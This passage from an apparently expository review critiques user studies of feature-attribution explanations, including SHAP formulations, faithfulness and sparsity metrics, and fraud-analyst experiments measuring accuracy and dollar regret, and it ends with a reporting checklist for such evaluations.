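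It is also unclear whether professional analysts respond differently to each formulation. The regression estimates the overall accuracy, clarity and confidence of the five professionals in the study, all close to everyone else's, but doesn't separately estimate their responses to each formulation. An appendix describes the filtered formulation as confusing to professional analysts, but the odds ratio of 0.68 is based on all 37 participants.

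The researchers recommend the marginal, joint-marginal or conditional formulation to designers who want clear explanations. But they also advise caution with the conditional formulation, along with the counterfactual one, because both inflate confidence. By these results, the marginal and joint-marginal formulations are safer, though only the joint-marginal one was reliably clearer than average.

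### Should the metrics predict what people think?

The researchers then used each explanation's metric scores to predict how clear participants found it and how confident they felt. No metric was positively associated with either. The averages in the two tables partly agree with this, since the filtered and zero-baseline formulations have the highest insertion scores and the lowest clarity ratings.

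It isn't obvious that faithfulness scores should be associated with participants' impressions. A participant sees four bars and has no access to the model's workings, so she can judge only whether the bars look sensible. When a model is flawed, as the watermark classifier is, a faithful explanation looks wrong. A faithfulness metric that always agreed with people's impressions would wrongly give that explanation a low score.

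Sarpong and Commey treat faithfulness, stability and usefulness to people as separate quantities that can't substitute for one another. They point to ERASER, a benchmark in which people mark the words that justify a label. Even methods that score well on model-based metrics often miss the marked words. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues similarly conclude that designers should use such metrics to debug explanations, not to predict how people will react. Their results support this advice but don't show that the metrics fail to measure faithfulness.

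A metric can be built to track human opinion. In computer vision, *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* introduces a score trained on a large set of human judgements to predict which explanations people will prefer. A high score is evidence that people will like an explanation, but the explanation may still misdescribe the model.

Sparsity is a more plausible predictor of clarity, because it concerns how much there is to read. The researchers report a negative association between sparsity and confidence, and take it as evidence against the idea that shorter explanations are easier to understand. But their measure, the L1/L2 ratio, is lower for sparser explanations. If they entered the ratio directly, a negative association means that people were less confident when explanations were denser. Their conclusion follows only if they reversed the scale first, and they don't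 state in the text whether they did.

The averages for the eight formulations are not enough to tell whether denser explanations raise confidence. The conditional and counterfactual explanations are among the densest and raised confidence the most, which fits the researchers' interpretation. But the uniform explanations are about as dense and had no effect on confidence. Across all eight, the correlation between the sparsity rank and the odds ratio for confidence is 0.18, which is negligible for so few points.

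Even if the researchers did reverse the scale, the four-bar display hid most differences in sparsity from the participants. In a model with 20 features, the ratio is 2 if four attributions are 1 and the rest are 0. If four are 1 and the other sixteen are 0.5, the ratio is 4.24, close to the maximum of 4.47. Both explanations would look the same on the screen. Participants could still see differences in the balance among the four bars, since a very sparse explanation has one long bar and three short ones. They may have felt less sure when a single feature accounted for almost everything. The researchers would have had to vary the number of bars to find out whether people prefer shorter explanations.

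### Two earlier experiments with fraud analysts

Two earlier experiments tested only professionals. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave three fraud analysts real online purchases that were hard for a deployed model to classify. The analysts worked first with the transaction data alone, then with the model's score added, and finally with an explanation as well. The explanations showed six of the model's 111 features and came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a method specific to tree models.

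| Information shown | Reviews | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 45.7 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 43.0 s |

Half of the transactions in the sample were fraudulent, so guessing would have given 50% accuracy. The analysts worked faster with the score, but their accuracy fell to barely above that level. Explanations appeared to recover most of the lost accuracy, but none of the improvements over the score alone was statistically significant. The paper's summary nevertheless states that all three explanations improved accuracy.

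In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and the same merchant. To make the setting more realistic, they kept fraud at its actual rate of 15%, let the analysts pass suspicious cases to a senior colleague, and used 500 transactions in each condition. They also added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp.

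They replaced accuracy with percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that the analysts' mistakes cost the merchant. With the values they chose for the costs, it is

$$\mathrm{PDR}=\frac{0.8\cdot(\text{value of blocked legitimate sales})+3\cdot(\text{value of approved frauds})}{4\cdot(\text{value of all legitimate sales})}$$

The 4 in the denominator counts each legitimate sale plus the customer's future business, which they put at three times the value of the sale. An approved fraud costs almost four times as much as a blocked legitimate sale of the same value. Accuracy weights the two mistakes equally, and at this fraud rate an analyst who approved everything would score 85%, higher than the real analysts in any condition. If all transactions had the same value, approving everything would give a regret of about 13%, worse than the real analysts' regret in any condition.

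| Information shown | Dollar regret | Accuracy | Average time | "Sure" of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79.2 s | 12% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51.3 s | 24% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67.3 s | 27% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 65.6 s | 33% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 57.7 s | 36% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56.3 s | About the same as with the score |
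| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62.2 s | About the same as with the score |

This time the score raised accuracy instead of lowering it. Neither real nor fake explanations measurably improved the analysts' decisions, and TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. The analysts could tell real explanations from fake ones, rating the quality of information much lower for the fakes, but they made about equally good decisions with both.

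The increase in confidence that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found also appears here, but it was significant only for LIME and TreeInterpreter. For SHAP, the rise from 24% to 27% could be chance. The rate at which analysts sent cases to a senior colleague also hardly changed, though it should have fallen if they had really been surer of their decisions. Participants in the 2026 study could not escalate cases, so its evidence of inflated confidence is entirely self-reported.

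Self-reports can also be inconsistent. In the 2021 experiment, the analysts rated LIME worst for helping them decide faster. The researchers thought this was because its explanations varied so little, with one feature appearing in 90% of them. When Amarasinghe and colleagues asked the same three people about confidence and the quality of the information, LIME got the highest ratings of any explainer. The questions weren't identical, but one such rating isn't enough to justify choosing a method.

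None of the three studies found a reliable gain in accuracy from adding an explanation to the score. The studies aren't independent, because two researchers at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, Jesus and Bizarro, worked on all three, and the same three analysts took part in the first two. Both early experiments also introduced the conditions in a fixed order. Amarasinghe and colleagues showed TreeSHAP first among the explainers and the fake explanations last, when the analysts may already have learned to ignore explanations. The 2026 study avoids this problem with random assignment.

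*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) compared the same three explainers using simulated users instead of analysts. It scored how well each explanation matched the features that analysts consider important. For fraudulent transactions, the average scores were 2.21 for TreeInterpreter, 2.15 for TreeSHAP and 2.05 for LIME, with overlapping intervals. All three averages fell to between 1.2 and 1.3 for legitimate transactions, because analysts who see no sign of fraud treat every feature as about equally important. An explanation that shows only a few features may therefore seem unnatural for legitimate transactions, which make up most of an analyst's work.

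### What to report with the scores

Readers can't tell which of the eight formulations the early experiments tested. Jesus and colleagues ran SHAP with its default settings and didn't name the value function, so we can't compare their 59.7% with any row of the 2026 results. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist to prevent such omissions. The right-hand column applies each item to a comparison of formulations.

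| Checklist item | What a comparison of formulations should state |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | Which model, and whether the attributions explain a probability or the log odds |
| 2. Features and display | How categories are encoded, what is grouped, and how many attributions readers see |
| 3. Reference | The baseline, or the source and number of background rows |
| 4. Value function | The formulation, and how any conditional distribution was estimated |
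| 5. Coalitions | Whether all of them were evaluated, or how many were sampled and how |
| 6. Axioms | Which ones hold, and whether they hold for the model or only for the game |
| 7. Approximation | The error for each formulation, the random seeds and the variation between runs |
| 8. Sanity check | Whether the attributions change when the model's parameters or the training labels are randomised |
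| 9. Faithfulness and stability | At least one score of each kind |
| 10. Known failure modes | Which ones are likely here, such as strongly correlated features |

Item 9 needs more detail than the checklist requires, including what replaced the deleted features and how large the perturbations were. Velmurugan and colleagues warn that results on tabular data often change with such settings, so a score may reflect the evaluation procedure more than the explanation.

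Even Sarpong and Commey's example of a complete report, for a credit model explained with TreeSHAP, omits two details. They give an infidelity of 0.012 for random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, but don't state whether they first converted the attributions into changes per unit of each feature, as the formula requires. They also include no stability score, although item 9 calls for one.

The checklist needs more entries for experiments with people. A report should state how many participants do the job in real life and whether one condition had no explanation. A condition with a fake explanation is also valuable, because it can show whether an explanation's content matters or only its presence. The report should state how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other, and give an interval for any effect described as absent. It should also state which direction of each metric counts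 as better in the regression, because "sparsity lowers confidence" and "a higher L1/L2 ratio lowers confidence" sound alike but are opposite findings.
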